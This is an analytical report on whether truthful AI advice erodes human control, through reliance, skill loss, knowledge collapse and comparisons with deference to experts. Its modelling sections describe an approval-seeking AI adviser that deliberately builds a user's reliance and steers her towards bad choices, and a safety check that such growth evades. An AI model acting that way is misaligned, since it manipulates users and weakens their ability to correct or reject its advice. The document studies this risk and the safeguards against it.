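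Suppose the treasurer repeatedly chooses between a sound loan, worth 1 to the town, and a bad one, worth 0. Alone, she always picks the sound one. If she follows her adviser 30 percent of the time and it always recommends the bad loan, she still picks the sound one 70 percent of the time. More generally, if she follows it a fraction ε of the time, the town is guaranteed an average of at least 1 − ε per decision.

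Oberman proves that a higher ε never raises this guarantee, whatever the person values. An adviser that she follows 50 percent of the time can imitate one that she follows 30 percent of the time. In two fifths of the cases where she would obey, it can recommend whatever she was going to do anyway, which leaves it influencing 30 percent of her decisions. It can therefore do all the harm that the other adviser can, and perhaps more, so her guarantee can't be higher with it. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything she could do, which is realistic for a chatbot.

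The model also shows how a safety check can miss growing reliance. A regulator might require that no single message shift the treasurer's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance. Every message would pass, because a message can affect her behaviour only when she relies on the adviser. Her reliance could still climb from 0 to 90 percent over repeated rounds.

### When it pays to build reliance

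The adviser in the model earns a reward equal to the user's approval. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The message that builds reliance lowers approval by c in that round. But Oberman assumes that people who already defer are less critical, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round.

How much the adviser gains depends on its patience, which the model represents with a discount factor, γ (gamma). A reward one round later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Starting from no reliance, one reliance-building message adds αη to approval in the next round, αη(1 − δ) in the round after that, and so on. With discounting, these gains add up to

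γαη / [1 − γ(1 − δ)]

The message pays for itself if this total is greater than c, which happens when

γ > c / [αη + c(1 − δ)]

An adviser whose patience is at or below this threshold does best by just answering. A more patient adviser does better by building some reliance, and if reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to build it first and then go back to answering.

In Oberman's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 is above it. In an unlimited relationship, its first reliance-building message lowers its immediate payoff by 0.1 and raises its discounted later payoff by 0.19. If reliance goes back to zero after every session, only the gain within that session counts. That gain is about 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round one, so the adviser's best policy builds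 reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

Going from 15 to 16 rounds changes the adviser's best strategy far less than making the relationship unlimited does. The same formulas imply that in a 16-round session the adviser should send only one reliance-building message, which raises ε from 0 to 1 percent and gains the adviser about 0.002. In an unlimited relationship, it should send 64 of them, which raises ε to about 47 percent.

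The adviser in the example is also peculiar, because its reward depends on the person's approval and not on how well she does. Even its "maximally helpful" answer therefore steers her towards the option she values at zero. A truthful adviser would presumably serve her better. But truthfulness alone wouldn't remove the incentive to build reliance, since an adviser could build it by accurately reminding the treasurer how often it had been right.

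### What caps and memory resets achieve

One safeguard is to cap ε at a fixed value, whatever happens in the conversation. For example, the town might require the treasurer to make at least 80 percent of her decisions before seeing any advice. In the loan example, this would guarantee her a sound loan at least 80 percent of the time. But the adviser could still gain by building reliance up to the cap.

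A cap also can't undo what the adviser has already caused. Suppose the cap is 5 percent, and every month the adviser recommends selling the town's water company, which the town could never buy back. The chance that the treasurer sells it within three years is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84 percent. Oberman uses a similar example, with a bad state that nobody can leave, to prove that even a very low cap can't prevent this kind of loss.

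For decisions in general, Oberman shows that a cap limits the lost guarantee to the cap divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is now the weight on the person's own future. This limit is informative only if the cap is below 1 − γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, even a 5 percent cap gives a limit equal to the most the person could lose.

The other safeguard is a reset, which returns reliance to its starting level after a certain number of rounds. If these sessions are short enough, the adviser has no incentive to build reliance. But a reset can't bring back the water company, and it doesn't limit how much reliance an adviser could build within a session. It also helps little if people arrive already trusting the adviser.

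In the model, a reset is a memory wipe, but a developer can erase only the AI's memory, not the user's. A treasurer who had stopped using her spreadsheet wouldn't start again just because her AI adviser had forgotten their earlier conversations. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, because a cap restricts good advice along with bad, and a reset makes the adviser less useful for long projects.

### If good answers build reliance too

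In Oberman's example, a plain helpful answer has η = 0, so it builds no reliance. According to the paper's supplement, reliance moves "never with advice quality", a deliberate choice that lets the guarantee hold however good or bad the advice is. But in the paper's driving example, the driver stops checking because the directions are usually right. *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* assumes the opposite, that each good result makes the assistant seem more reliable and the user's own judgment seem less worth using.

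Experimental evidence suggests that correct answers build trust. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people try to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose between two pictures, saw a computer's recommendation, chose again and learned whether they were right. They then rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. On average, trust rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after correct recommendations and fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after wrong ones, depending on the participants' own answers. Final trust averaged 57 when the computer was right 70 percent of the time, 74 when it was right 80 percent of the time and 82 at 90 percent.

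The computer only suggested "left" or "right", so it couldn't have gained people's trust through flattery. But the experiment measured how trust changed, which is not the same as how often people followed the advice, and participants got immediate feedback.

Oberman's equation can show what happens if truthful answers build reliance. The calculations from here to the end of the next subsection are this report's, not Oberman's, and their rates are illustrative guesses. Suppose reliance builds at a rate of η = 0.05 with each truthful answer and fades at δ = 0.02. It then settles at 0.05/0.07, or about 71 percent, although the adviser never tries to increase it. If each round is a month and the treasurer starts at zero, she will follow the adviser on 42 percent of decisions after one year, 59 percent after two and 66 percent after three.

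Shortening sessions to remove the adviser's incentive would not change this, because the adviser has no such incentive. A cap would still work, and so would a reset that lowered the treasurer's reliance.

To find out whether truthfulness itself makes the difference, we need to compare this adviser with a less truthful one. Suppose an answer that the treasurer finds to be wrong builds no reliance and removes an extra 15 percent of what she has. That makes the rate for errors three times the rate for correct answers, roughly the ratio that Yang and colleagues found for trust. If she finds a share n of all answers to be wrong, her reliance settles on average near

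0.05(1 − n) / [0.05(1 − n) + 0.02 + 0.15n]

An error she doesn't notice builds reliance just as a correct answer would.

| Adviser's error rate | Reliance if she finds every error | Reliance if she finds one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% | 56% | 68% |
| 30% | 35% | 62% |

When the person taking advice finds every error, she relies on the most truthful adviser twice as much as on the least truthful one. When she finds only one error in five, the difference is small. This agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that a good record made AI more persuasive only when people received feedback.

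Their experiments also suggest that reliance doesn't usually start near zero. In the equation, the starting level affects how long reliance takes to settle but not where it settles, so someone who began at 90 percent would drift down to 71 percent.

### Whether a weaker guarantee is a real loss

Oberman's measure can show a loss even when the adviser improves someone's decisions. Suppose the treasurer is right on 70 percent of decisions by herself and eventually learns of every error the adviser makes. The last column of the table shows how often she would still be right if the adviser started giving only wrong answers and she kept following it just as often.

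| Adviser | Reliance | Decisions she gets right | Right decisions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 56% | 81% | 31% |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 70% | 90% | 21% |

The more truthful adviser helps her make better decisions, as Evans and colleagues argue in their case for truthful AI. But it also gives her a weaker guarantee, and the acceleration argument is right about that.

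Oberman calculates the total loss as the harm from past steering plus the guarantee lost, minus a credit for the help the adviser actually gives. With the 1 percent adviser, the treasurer loses 49 points of guarantee but receives a credit of 69, so she gains 20 points overall. Oberman also considers a benevolent adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. In this case, the credit exactly cancels the loss, although the guarantee has still fallen to 1 − ε.

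Oberman tracks the guarantee separately because of the republican idea of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The treasurer's adviser could likewise change if its developer released a faulty update or started earning commission on bonds.

A worst-case measure is too broad because it treats nearly all trust as a loss of power. A patient who takes whatever her doctor prescribes has almost no guarantee against a doctor who wants to poison her. Few people would say she has lost control of her health, since pharmacists, licensing boards and the threat of prison make poisoning very unlikely. The guarantee shows how much someone could lose, but we also need to know how likely the worst case is.

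We also need to know how quickly the treasurer would react, because the measure assumes that she would keep following a harmful adviser as often as before. When participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments received feedback, they trusted a consistently wrong model much less, so the measure would exaggerate their loss. The measure is more realistic for decisions like refinancing the loan, where the treasurer might never find out that the advice was bad.

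The worst case also depends on what the adviser can say. If regular testing or the law reliably prevented it from stating falsehoods, some of the most harmful messages would be impossible. The treasurer's guarantee would then be at least as high at any given level of reliance, and probably higher. She still wouldn't be fully protected, because the adviser could mislead her with a selective briefing like the ones about the library. A record of truthfulness alone doesn't protect her in this way, because the next version could still lie. It can also weaken her guarantee by making her rely on the adviser more.

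### When skill fades as well

Oberman compares a person's position with what she could have done alone at the start, and assumes that she could still do it. The paper acknowledges that unaided ability may fade with disuse, and that neither a cap on influence nor a reset would limit this loss. If the unaided accuracy of the treasurer in the table above fell from 70 to 55 percent, she would still get 86 percent of decisions right with the 1 percent adviser, down from 90, and her guarantee would fall from 21 to 17 percent. The town would hardly notice either change while the adviser was working well.

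*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a person's skill and reliance on AI change over time. Skill rises when people do the work themselves and fades when they delegate it. People delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do, so in the model reliance can grow without the AI seeking influence. In the long run, a person almost always ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

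Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how much of her work a person delegates at first. Suppose she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's standard settings, she ends up fully skilled if she starts by delegating less than a third of her work. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the model implies that she must start below about 1 percent to end up fully skilled. Better AI therefore makes the loss of skill more likely, consistent with the acceleration argument. But people in the model respond to how good the AI seems, so overestimating an AI has the same effect on delegation as improving it.

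Huang and Vishnoi also prove that people who use AI eventually perform worse than they would have without it, even if they do better at first. This result depends on the optimistic assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If the treasurer could never forecast as well as her adviser, delegating might give the town better forecasts permanently, although she would still lose the ability to check them.

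*Managing the Human Fallback (2026)* models how firms manage workers' skills. In the model, a more reliable AI reduces both the need for human skill and the opportunities to practise it. For a worker less capable than the AI, the largest share of the gap she can close in one period is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the AI's reliability. That product falls from 0.09 to about 0.01 as reliability rises from 90 to 99 percent, so in this model just telling workers to stay engaged would achieve little once the AI was very reliable.

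The models differ on whether small initial differences can have permanent effects. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System (2026)* simulates many users, and good AI raises their average trust from 0.375 to 0.871. Adding feedback cuts their rate of checking from 0.292 to 0.004. Yet groups that start with high or low trust reach the same final state, so the main simulation lacks the kind of tipping point that Huang and Vishnoi describe. A simplified version of the model has one, but only when the feedback is strong.

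The models largely assume that good AI causes dependence, so they aren't independent evidence for it. *The enrichment paradox (2026)* also has people delegate more when AI is more capable than they are. It compares its predictions with real data, but it uses a different rate of decline for each field, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. It also treats the 17 percent result from the Turkish high school as a decline in ability, when that figure is the gap between students who had used a chatbot and students who hadn't.

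Huang and Vishnoi propose a better test. Researchers would record how much of their work people delegate, occasionally test them without AI, and use the results to estimate the tipping point. If the model is right, people who start on opposite sides of the tipping point should move further apart over time, even when they use the same AI.

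## From personal dependence to a society's loss of influence

The fifth step of the acceleration argument is that human choices shape less of what happens as more people hand decisions to AI. There is a serious theoretical case that people could lose influence as AI replaces them, but much of it applies whether or not the AI is truthful. Truthfulness matters most where people use AI to make decisions or learn. There, widespread deference could lead people to make the same mistakes and add less to shared knowledge, even if each had good reason to defer.

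### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. People influence these systems explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because a state that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and the paper cites them as examples of what happens when this incentive is weak.

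If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies and would have less reason to care how its citizens were doing. People could still vote, but they would have less leverage if the government ignored them. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order they think is wrong, and automating their jobs would remove that check. Firms and states that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that didn't. A loss of influence in one area could spread to others, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to lobby for weaker labour laws.

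None of this requires AI to deceive anyone or seek power. It also doesn't require anyone to lose a skill or defer to AI, so the argument is broader than the fifth step. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI loses some economic influence even if she never believes anything it tells her.

The argument rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons, not on measurements of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that researchers could take, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how complex legislation has become.

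### Where truthfulness matters

The table lists some of the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with a rough judgment of how much truthfulness would affect each.

| Source of people's influence | How AI could weaken it | Likely effect of truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employers use AI instead of workers | Small, though employers may replace people sooner with AI they don't need to check |
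| Taxes and military service | The state no longer needs its citizens' money or soldiers | Small |
| Political decisions | Politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means | Large, but it could strengthen or weaken people's influence |
| Culture | AI writes and selects much of what people read and watch | Moderate, because true stories can also be selective |

Truthful AI could strengthen or weaken people's influence over political decisions, because it can help them question officials but can also lead them to defer to its advice. A resident who could never have read the town's 300-page budget could ask an AI where the money goes and raise the answer at a council meeting. But if the treasurer, the councillors and the resident all ask the same AI and accept its answer, the meeting may do little to check that answer. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people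 may similarly need more AI to review government decisions made with AI.

### When everyone relies on the same adviser

Suppose a state finance committee has 21 members who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote will be right about 97 percent of the time, because the members' mistakes tend to cancel out. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785.

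Now suppose every member adopts the answer of an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time. Each member becomes much more accurate, but the committee becomes less accurate, because it is right only when the adviser is. If the members instead voted on their own judgment and counted the adviser's answer as about three and a half extra votes, the committee would be right about 99 percent of the time.

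This works only while the members are skilled enough themselves. If each were right 60 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 83 percent of the time, and they should copy the adviser. Real committee members also read the same newspapers and share prejudices, so their errors are less independent than in this example.

Shared errors can also do more damage than scattered ones. Suppose 1,000 town treasurers each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a new kind of bond. About 100 towns will make the mistake. If all the treasurers instead follow one adviser with a 1 percent chance of misjudging the bond, either every town makes the mistake or none does, and the average falls to 10 towns. The shared adviser is the better choice unless a mistake made everywhere at once harms each town more than ten times as much as an isolated one. That could happen if all 1,000 towns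 had to sell the same bonds in the same week.

A more truthful adviser makes such failures rarer, but it also gives more towns a reason to use it. How much this matters depends on how many separate advisers there are and whether they make the same mistakes.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for keeping advisers separate. It models AI systems that combine what people know and influence what people learn next. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one global system there makes people worse at learning about at least one of the things they need to know.

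People can also repeat an AI's mistake without asking it anything themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article in her own words. AI detectors wouldn't flag the article, although the model chose the films. If a hundred journalists did this, a reader comparing their articles would find a consensus that came from one source. The paper acknowledges that journalists who rely on Google's top results already create the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

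### When people stop adding to what everyone knows

When the treasurer investigates a loan, she may learn something that would help other towns. In her first year with the AI adviser, she might have posted a question about bond contracts on a forum for treasurers, where hundreds of others could have read the answers. Now she asks the adviser instead, so other treasurers don't see the answer.

Something like this seems to have happened among programmers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024). In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the discussion may simply have moved to private chats and company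 websites.

Early ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code, so the decline doesn't show that people withdraw from public discussion because AI is truthful. Immediate, private answers may have been enough to draw them away.

Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) describes another way for shared knowledge to shrink. Language models tend to produce answers near the centre of what they learned, so people who rely on them may rarely encounter unusual ideas. Over time, the range of information available to people could narrow. The Decoder reports his example of a user who asks what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy". The model hasn't made anything up, but a user who stops there won't hear about supply shortages or energy prices. Truthfulness alone therefore doesn't prevent this narrowing. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), the narrowing also gives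 the few companies whose models people use more power over which ideas spread.

### How more accurate AI can leave people worse off

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows mathematically how good advice could undermine shared knowledge. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer-reviewed.

In their model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. The treasurer needs general knowledge, such as how municipal bonds work, and local knowledge, such as when her town will need cash. When she puts effort into a decision, she learns about her town and adds a little to the general knowledge treasurers share. She benefits from the local knowledge, but her contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her results, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

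The AI supplies only local knowledge. It is honest in the sense that matters here, because its errors are random and people know how large they tend to be. People use its advice as well as they can, and each of them is better off for having it at the time. But they also make less effort, so general knowledge grows more slowly. In simplified notation, it changes from one period to the next as follows:

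X(next) = 1 / [1/(X + kE) + s]

X is how precise general knowledge is, E is people's average effort, and k is how much that effort adds to general knowledge. The world keeps changing, so knowledge goes out of date at a rate that depends on s. If people make no effort, X shrinks towards zero.

How far effort falls depends on its elasticity, meaning how strongly people respond to the reward for a little more effort. Halving that reward halves effort if the elasticity is 1, but halving the reward cuts effort by 94 percent if the elasticity is 4.

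The table shows where the model eventually settles with k = 10, s = 0.25, an elasticity of 1 and a starting precision of 1 for local knowledge. These settings are illustrative and don't come from the paper or data. AI accuracy is one divided by the variance of the AI's errors, and a decision succeeds only if both kinds of knowledge are accurate enough.

| AI accuracy | Effort, compared with no AI | General knowledge accurate enough | Local knowledge accurate enough | Decisions that succeed |
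|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| 1 | 44% | 76% | 85% | 65% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% | 92% | 63% |
| 5 | 2% | 45% | 99% | 45% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 20% | 99.9% | 20% |

A moderately accurate AI improves decisions, but a very accurate one eventually makes them much worse than having no AI. With the very accurate AI, the treasurer would know almost exactly when her town needed cash, but neither she nor anyone else would understand bonds well enough to use that information. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that, under their assumptions, welfare always starts to fall beyond some level of accuracy and keeps falling towards zero as accuracy increases.

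If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can also fall so low that it keeps shrinking until none is left. When very little is left, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 6 and general knowledge falls to a tenth of its already low level. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a hundredth, but the effort people make falls to a thousandth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. A society that starts with enough general knowledge can avoid this collapse if AI accuracy is below a certain level, but collapse is inevitable above that level.

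### What the result depends on

The prediction depends heavily on the basic model's assumptions that AI never supplies general knowledge and that local knowledge is worthless without it. The first assumption describes current chatbots poorly, because they will explain how bonds work as readily as they recommend one. A treasurer who knew nothing about bonds could also benefit from following good advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that the internet and other tools already spread general knowledge well, so AI adds little.

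They relax some of these assumptions. If AI also gets better at pooling what people know, very accurate AI still does harm unless the pooling improves fast enough. If AI produces some general knowledge by itself, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. All else equal, better pooling always raises welfare. An AI that helped the treasurer write up what she had learned for other towns would therefore help counter the collapse.

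Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI already produces general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity the trap depends on. It probably varies between jobs, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and won't stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. To estimate the elasticity, Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying organisations that adopt AI at different times and tracking how much their staff contribute to public knowledge.

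In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model assumes everyone in a generation is identical and that generations don't overlap. Real towns have retired treasurers who remember how things worked and can teach their successors. Their teaching could slow a collapse, though not indefinitely if the successors never practised enough to teach others.

People could also recover by noticing when copied answers fail. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' (2026) simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which copying others takes less effort than investigating, so it spreads until the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. Adding an AI that learned from the population didn't solve the problem, but the population did better when people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves. They could do this only if they noticed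 the failure and still knew how to learn, and the acceleration argument casts doubt on both.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggest making personal advice less precise. If general knowledge had already fallen too far, a regulator would first suppress the advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently limit the advice's precision. An AI could do this without lying by giving a wide range instead of its best estimate. But developers have little reason to make their products worse. Kallel and El Louadi consider international limits on accuracy politically unrealistic and prefer better ways of sharing what people learn.

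The model gives the acceleration argument some theoretical support, since in it more accurate advice reduces people's collective knowledge. But the model concerns precise advice, not truthfulness itself. A truthful AI that taught people about bonds, or helped them share what they knew, could increase that knowledge.

### Whether the AI would have to be misaligned

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the convincing versions of their story either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. The author guesses that everyone losing influence to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

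The author's economic argument is that people would still own companies and investments after their wages disappeared. Aligned AI could invest for them, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. In the comments, Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would need the state to keep serving them just as it had less reason to. Truthfulness does little to settle this disagreement, since an AI could accurately explain to someone with no savings why she has no investment income, and she would still have none.

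Kulveit also questioned what "aligned" means. An AI that did what its developer wanted could still contribute to the problem if it served an institution rather than the people nominally in charge. He compared those people to the British king, who has little say in how the government spends the taxes collected in his name. A government's AI might serve the state while ministers approved whatever it recommended. If it served the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship.

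The essay's author asked why ministers wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The comparison shows that formal authority can outlast real influence, but the history is weak evidence that people would give up influence without resisting.

### Whether honest advisers would warn people

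The essay's main argument about honesty is that leaders with truthful AI would learn that they were about to lose power. The author doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would keep competing if their assistants told them the competition would end in catastrophe. Only a few people would need to coordinate, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate.

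This is a good reply to the version of the acceleration argument in which people lose influence because they never realise what is happening. Deference could even help, since people who trusted their advisers would take a warning from them seriously. A bad adviser might not notice the problem, or a flattering one might hide it.

One commenter replied that leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones. The essay's author partly agreed, and thought AI advisers were more likely to give enough warning of everyone's death than of a future much worse than it could have been. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that leaders might knowingly accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and left AI in control afterwards. Others would then feel pressure to accept similar deals. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

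The knowledge-collapse model supports these replies. Nobody in it is deceived, but knowing about the collapse wouldn't give anyone a reason to work harder alone. The treasurer's adviser might truthfully tell her that few towns could still manage their finances without it. She could believe this and still do nothing, because retraining her staff would be expensive and wouldn't restore the other towns' skills. Honest warnings would help only if the towns could act together, for example by agreeing to pay for shared training.

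The essay also considers a scenario in which truthful AI becomes hard to find. Companies might stop offering it on some subjects because it made them look bad, and users and governments might prefer AI that justified what they were already doing, so nobody would receive a warning. The author found this more convincing than expected but still didn't consider it a major risk, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. In this scenario, people lose influence partly because they lack truthful AI, which is the reverse of the acceleration argument.

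### The danger of deferring too little

The essay goes further and argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that was better in all three respects might serve them better than they could themselves. On this view, politicians would be right to ask such an AI which laws to pass.

This argument has some force. If a government overruled good medical or economic advice, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overruled a perfect AI, people could die. Someone who measures influence only by how many decisions people make will miss this harm.

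But the argument assumes that people can tell whether an AI is well aligned and will stay that way. Another commenter pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not killed or starved a large share of their citizens, and suggested that this is because the governments needed them. People who were no longer needed would have less protection if the AI or the institution using it turned out to be worse than they had thought. That protection is the social counterpart of the guarantee in Oberman's model, which can fall while a person's decisions improve.

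Both concerns can be right, because following advice is different from giving up the power to reject it. A town could accept almost all of its adviser's recommendations and still keep most of its influence if the council could dismiss the adviser and someone else could run the finances. If no one else could run them, the council would keep its legal right to dismiss the adviser but would find it very hard to use.

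## What centuries of deference to experts show

People relied on experts they couldn't check long before anyone built AI. Someone who doubts the acceleration argument can use this history to make an argument with three premises:

1. Societies have long deferred to bodies, such as the medical profession and the civil service, whose work most people can't check.
2. Those societies kept control of their own direction.
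3. Deferring to truthful AI is similar in the ways that matter.

If all three claims are true, people could defer to truthful AI without losing control. The first is hard to dispute. The second holds for some societies and some experts, mostly where people could hold experts to account through methods that took decades or centuries to develop. The third is the weakest, because several of those methods depend on having many experts who can replace one another.

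### Who makes the argument

The full argument is mostly implicit. It underlies the common remark that people board planes without understanding aerodynamics, but writers on AI usually defend only part of it.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, comes closest to making the argument explicitly. Laypeople act reasonably and ethically when they defer to doctors or engineers whose reasoning they can't follow, so Ross argues that society could also accept some opaque AI systems. In Ross's view, people trust experts mainly because of the nature of expertise and the institutions that verify it, not because they believe experts are good. If so, the same kind of trust could extend to AI.

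Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts, and would allow opaque AI in high-stakes decisions only if people and transparent systems don't already do the work on the same scale, no transparent system could practically do it, and nobody could explain the AI's method in the time available. The treasurer's adviser might fail the first condition, because treasurers already forecast their own towns' receipts. Ross asks only when using such AI is ethical, and doesn't claim that a society that used it everywhere would stay in control.

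Runciman's 2023 book *The Handover* describes states and corporations as artificial agents that people began building a few hundred years ago. They made people richer, safer and healthier, but Runciman also thinks they are dangerous. The Kirkus review of the book quotes his view that they are "both like and unlike AIs".

### How patients won back control

In 1847, the American Medical Association wrote in its first code of ethics that patients' obedience to a doctor's prescriptions should be "prompt and implicit". Courts later gave patients much more say in their treatment.

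| Year | Case | What the court held |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital | A surgeon who operates without an adult patient's consent commits an assault |
| 1957 | Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University, California | Doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs to give "informed consent" |
| 1972 | Canterbury v. Spence, Washington, D.C. | What a reasonable patient would want to know, not medical custom, determines which risks a doctor must disclose |
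| 1985 | Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital, United Kingdom | Doctors' own professional standards largely determine what they must disclose |
| 2015 | Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board, United Kingdom | Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives |

Doctors' attitudes changed too. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90 percent of doctors said they generally preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When researchers gave the same questionnaire to doctors at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them.

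Medical knowledge grew enormously over the same period, so people can gain control over experts even as the gap in knowledge widens. Courts required doctors to explain the options and let patients choose between them, so patients didn't have to learn medicine. A judge could enforce this without knowing how to operate on a spine, because the question in Canterbury was whether the surgeon should have told a 19-year-old about a roughly 1 percent risk of paralysis. A town could likewise demand that its AI adviser disclose the risks of a bond offer, even if nobody there could calculate them.

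But many patients sign consent forms they haven't understood, much as the treasurer signs budgets after a quick read. Courts have also failed to protect people from experts. In Buck v. Bell in 1927, the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck after experts testified that she, her mother and her baby were mentally deficient. The judges accepted the experts' opinion without testing it, and later research found that the evidence against the family was very poor. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, and for those people the second premise is false. If courts and hospitals used the same AI, judges might repeat its mistakes instead of correcting them.

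### Officials who know more than their masters

Weber's *Bureaucracy* gave a classic reason to doubt that legal authority over experts amounts to real control. Weber thought that anyone in charge of trained officials, whether a king, an elected president or a member of parliament, was like a dilettante facing an expert. According to Weber, for example, Prussian officials simply ignored Frederick the Great's angry decrees to abolish serfdom. The text is part of *Economy and Society*, which his widow published in 1921 and 1922 (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*).

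Weber also thought officials protected their advantage by keeping secrets. In his view, they preferred a poorly informed parliament and fought its attempts to gather expert knowledge independently. A truthful AI that answered every question would be better than such officials, provided politicians knew what to ask.

Yet Weber denied that being indispensable makes anyone powerful. He pointed out that slaves had no power in economies that ran on their labour. He left open whether bureaucracies were gaining power in modern states, saying it depended on the case. His argument weakens the claim that people lose influence when they become dependent, since a town that can't manage without its adviser may not have given the adviser any power.

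Deference to experts may have given power to whoever controls the experts. Weber observed that a well-organised bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who takes it over. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and when Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised to see his ministers carry on as if nothing had happened. Control of an AI that follows its developer's instructions could pass to someone else just as smoothly, and its users might not notice.

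Weber thought a constitutional king often had more influence over officials than an absolute monarch, because public criticism gave him information that didn't come from the officials. Rulers also appointed councils in which one expert could keep another in check. Weber's examples aren't a systematic comparison, but they suggest that a ruler's control over officials depended less on legal authority than on having other sources of information.

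### What makes experts answerable

Early scientists had few institutions to vouch for them. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian Steven Shapin argued that trust in seventeenth-century English science rested largely on the standing of the person making a claim. People believed a gentleman such as the chemist Robert Boyle partly because his independent income gave him little reason to lie and a reputation for lying would have ruined him. They were less willing to believe the technicians who carried out many of his experiments.

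People may judge an AI by its manner, even though it has no honour to lose. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) discusses how people come to credit AI with unusual objectivity or intelligence and defer to it on hard questions. According to the paper, AI can still be a legitimate authority on a task if users understand what it can and can't do. One example is a researcher who asks for summaries of articles she has already chosen.

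Societies later added more formal ways of keeping experts answerable. The table gives a rough judgment of how well each would work for AI.

| Safeguard | How it works on human experts | Whether it would work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival experts | They expose one another's mistakes, and clients can switch | Only if the systems make different mistakes and switching is practical |
| Licensing | A professional body tests experts and can bar bad ones | Partly, because a test of one version may not apply to the next |
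| Liability | Experts may have to pay for harm they cause through negligence | Partly, because a court can make the developer or user pay but can't punish the AI |
| Audit | An independent inspector examines their records and results | Well for results, less well for reasoning |
| Second opinions | A client asks somebody else | Well, and cheaply, if the second adviser is independent |
| Recruitment from the public | Experts live with the consequences of their own advice | Hardly at all, except through the developer's staff |

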